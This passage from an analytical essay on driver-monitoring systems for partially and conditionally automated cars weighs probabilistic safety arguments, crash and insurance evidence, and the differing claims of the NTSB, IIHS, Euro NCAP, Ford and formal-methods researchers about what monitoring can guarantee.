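where *f* is now the probability that a response fails. If one response in ten fails, there are between 10 and 11 collisions, compared with 50 without a monitor. The monitor would make matters worse only if more than about 80% of the responses failed. An imperfect monitor with a mediocre response can therefore be a large improvement, as long as someone has measured these rates on drivers like those who will use the car.

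### Where the reply holds

These replies are strongest for Level 3 cars that can make a safe stop. Such a car senses the road itself, so it can respond to a hazard it has detected even if the monitor was wrong about the driver. The guarantee comes from the stop, which the monitor makes necessary less often. An error by the monitor usually causes an extra stop or an unnecessary warning.

Level 3 still has the two gaps described earlier: the car may detect a hazard too late, and the driver may take over promptly but badly. In both cases, the guarantee again depends on how well the driver performs.

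At Level 2 the reply is much weaker, because the driver also has to notice the hazard. A "ready" verdict has to mean that the driver will see the danger unprompted, realise that the car will not deal with it, and act in time. Even if the monitor raises an alarm and the car begins to slow down, the car may still hit something it hasn't detected.

A probabilistic argument is possible at Level 2, but it relies on the car and the driver failing independently. Suppose a car fails to detect 1 stationary vehicle in 100, and the driver is unready in about 0.5% of the moments when the monitor is silent, as in the table's 90% row. Multiplying the two gives one encounter in roughly 19,000 in which neither responds. But both may fail for the same reason. If the car's misses happen mostly at night, when drivers might be unready 20% of the time, then with the same monitor the driver is unready in about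 2.5% of silent moments, and neither responds in about one encounter in 4,000. Both BlueCruise crashes happened at night, one of them with an impaired driver, and the NTSB judged that the conditions were likely beyond what the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* describes how to combine confidence in several monitored assumptions into one figure. One of its methods multiplies the estimated probabilities that each assumption holds, treating the assumptions as independent given certain facts. If a guarantee needs every assumption to hold, failures that tend to occur together make the product too pessimistic, which is the safe direction for an error. But in a Level 2 car, either the car or the driver is enough to prevent a crash, so a calculation that assumes independence is too optimistic when their failures tend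 to occur together.

### Crash records

If monitoring makes drivers readier, crashes should become rarer. Published evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not yet establish that they do.

The nearest thing to a direct test is a study of insurance claims. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes the study, in which its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined six bundles of safety features on Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. Claims for damage to other people's property were 13% less frequent with automatic emergency braking alone, and 39% less frequent with the largest bundle. The benefit generally grew with each added feature, but the bundle that added Driver Attention Alert, a warning for tired or distracted drivers, brought no further reduction.

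This is only weak evidence against monitoring. IIHS suggests that the alert may operate too rarely to affect claims, because it activates only after about 20 minutes of driving between 66 and 138 km/h and may not work without clear lane markings. The claims also can't be used to isolate what a monitor contributes during assisted driving. Still, the bundle with the alert did not look better, even though newer bundles also had improved versions of the older features, which should have helped it.

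Fitzharris and colleagues' estimate is much more favourable. They used an in-depth investigation of 393 serious crashes in the Australian state of Victoria to calculate that distraction or drowsiness contributed to 39.3% of crashes that put someone in hospital. They assumed that a monitor meeting Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol, together with the car's interventions, would prevent serious injury in 70% of those crashes. On that assumption, the benefits of fitting the monitor to every car and van would be 2.82 times the cost.

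The 70% is an assumption because, as Fitzharris and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has run a field trial of the warnings and interventions together. They based it on separate studies of warnings, emergency braking and lane keeping. One of the researchers, Lenné, works for the monitor maker Seeing Machines. Their result is still fairly robust, because the ratio rises in proportion to the assumed effectiveness and monitoring would pay for itself at about 25%. But a monitor that effective would leave three-quarters of these crashes, far more than a safety proof could allow.

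The cited trials of warnings mostly count lapses, not crashes. In a 22-month trial of 373 drivers of light commercial vehicles in Ireland, warnings had little effect on phone use or fatigued driving, but half of the drivers had their distraction events cut by more than half. In an Australian trial with 21 drivers, alarms reduced fatigue events by 55% and hard braking by 48%. If the monitor counts the events, drivers who learn to avoid triggering it will lower the count even if they are no more attentive. The fall in hard braking is therefore more persuasive, though the trial was small.

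Drivers' opinions are more favourable still. In IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025), nearly nine in ten owners of cars with Subaru's camera-based monitor said they used it most or all of the time, and most believed it made them safer drivers. This is encouraging for premise 4, because a monitor can only work if people leave it on, but it doesn't show that these owners crash less.

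Even a large fall in crashes among cars with driver monitors could easily be credited to the monitors when it has another cause, because these cars also tend to be newer and better equipped. A study of partial automation described by IIHS (2024) shows a similar problem. Nissan Rogues with the company's Level 2 system had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without any crash-avoidance features. But Jessica Cicchino, who ran the study, found the same apparent benefit on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. The difference was greatest in the dark, and the cars with the system were more likely to have good headlights.

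Poor records add to the difficulty. The United States does not require cars to record what a Level 2 system was doing in a crash. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB a month later, and in San Antonio the main BlueCruise module did not record the crash. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require records of driver alerts and monitor faults. These records would help investigators find cases where a monitor was wrong, though crash records alone are not enough to measure its sensitivity.

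### Who claims what for monitoring

The organisations involved mostly make more modest claims for monitoring than the four-premise argument requires.

The NTSB wants better monitors in every new Level 2 car, but it also writes that the "mere presence" of one does not automatically eliminate disengagement. It considers designing automation to keep drivers engaged a stronger approach. One example is steering shared by the driver and the car. Research cited by the NTSB found that such systems center the car in its lane less precisely but improve engagement, although this works only when drivers have their hands on the wheel. This approach aims to reduce unreadiness itself, and halving it from 5% to 2.5% would roughly halve every percentage in the table above, including the part that no camera can detect.

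IIHS regards monitoring as a way to limit a risk that automation can add. Its president, David Harkey, considers partial automation a convenience, like power windows or heated seats, rather than a safety technology. *On vehicle automation federal regulators have some catching up to do* says IIHS has yet to find consistent evidence that existing automated systems make driving safer. In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, Harkey warns that partial automation can introduce new risks when it lacks appropriate safeguards. A good IIHS rating therefore means that a system discourages misuse well, but not necessarily that its drivers are ready.

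Euro NCAP puts more weight on the car's response. To earn the highest ratings, a car must track the driver's eyes and head continuously and adjust its assistance systems to the driver's state (Euro NCAP, 2025). Rewarding the response makes sense given the dilemma, because detecting an unready driver achieves little by itself. But the stated aim is to reduce deaths and serious injuries, and a high rating is not a guarantee. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) welcomes the new tests but insists that voluntary ratings cannot replace legislation, and asks the European Commission to use the tests as a model when it next revises the law.

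In response to the BlueCruise investigation, a Ford spokesperson told WardsAuto that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because a monitor can work as designed and still wrongly classify a driver as ready. According to CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise*, Ford also pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol, and the board concluded that the crashes would have happened even with an updated version of BlueCruise. VDA claims that gaze monitoring can make up for the disadvantages of hands-free driving. This only compares hands-free with hands-on driving, so it could be true even if drivers in both groups are not ready often enough for a proof.

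Researchers in formal methods are the most explicit about what a failed check means. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* states that a guarantee no longer holds once its assumptions fail, and that the system has to switch to a backup controller, carry out a recovery manoeuvre or ask a human for help. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* accepts human intervention as a fallback but cautions that it may be possible only in specific settings.

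*Confidence Composition* also replaces the verdict of "ready" or "not ready" with a probability. The monitor has to be calibrated, so that when it gives an assumption a 97% chance of holding, the assumption holds in about 97% of such cases. If the probability has to be wrong, it should be too low, because a missed alarm is more dangerous than a false one. The researchers tested the method on an underwater vehicle and on a standard control problem in which a car has to climb a hill, and the combined monitors predicted safety failures better than the individual ones. To calibrate a driver monitor in the same way, engineers would need to know how often drivers with a score of 97% were actually ready, so they would again face the problem of labelling readiness.
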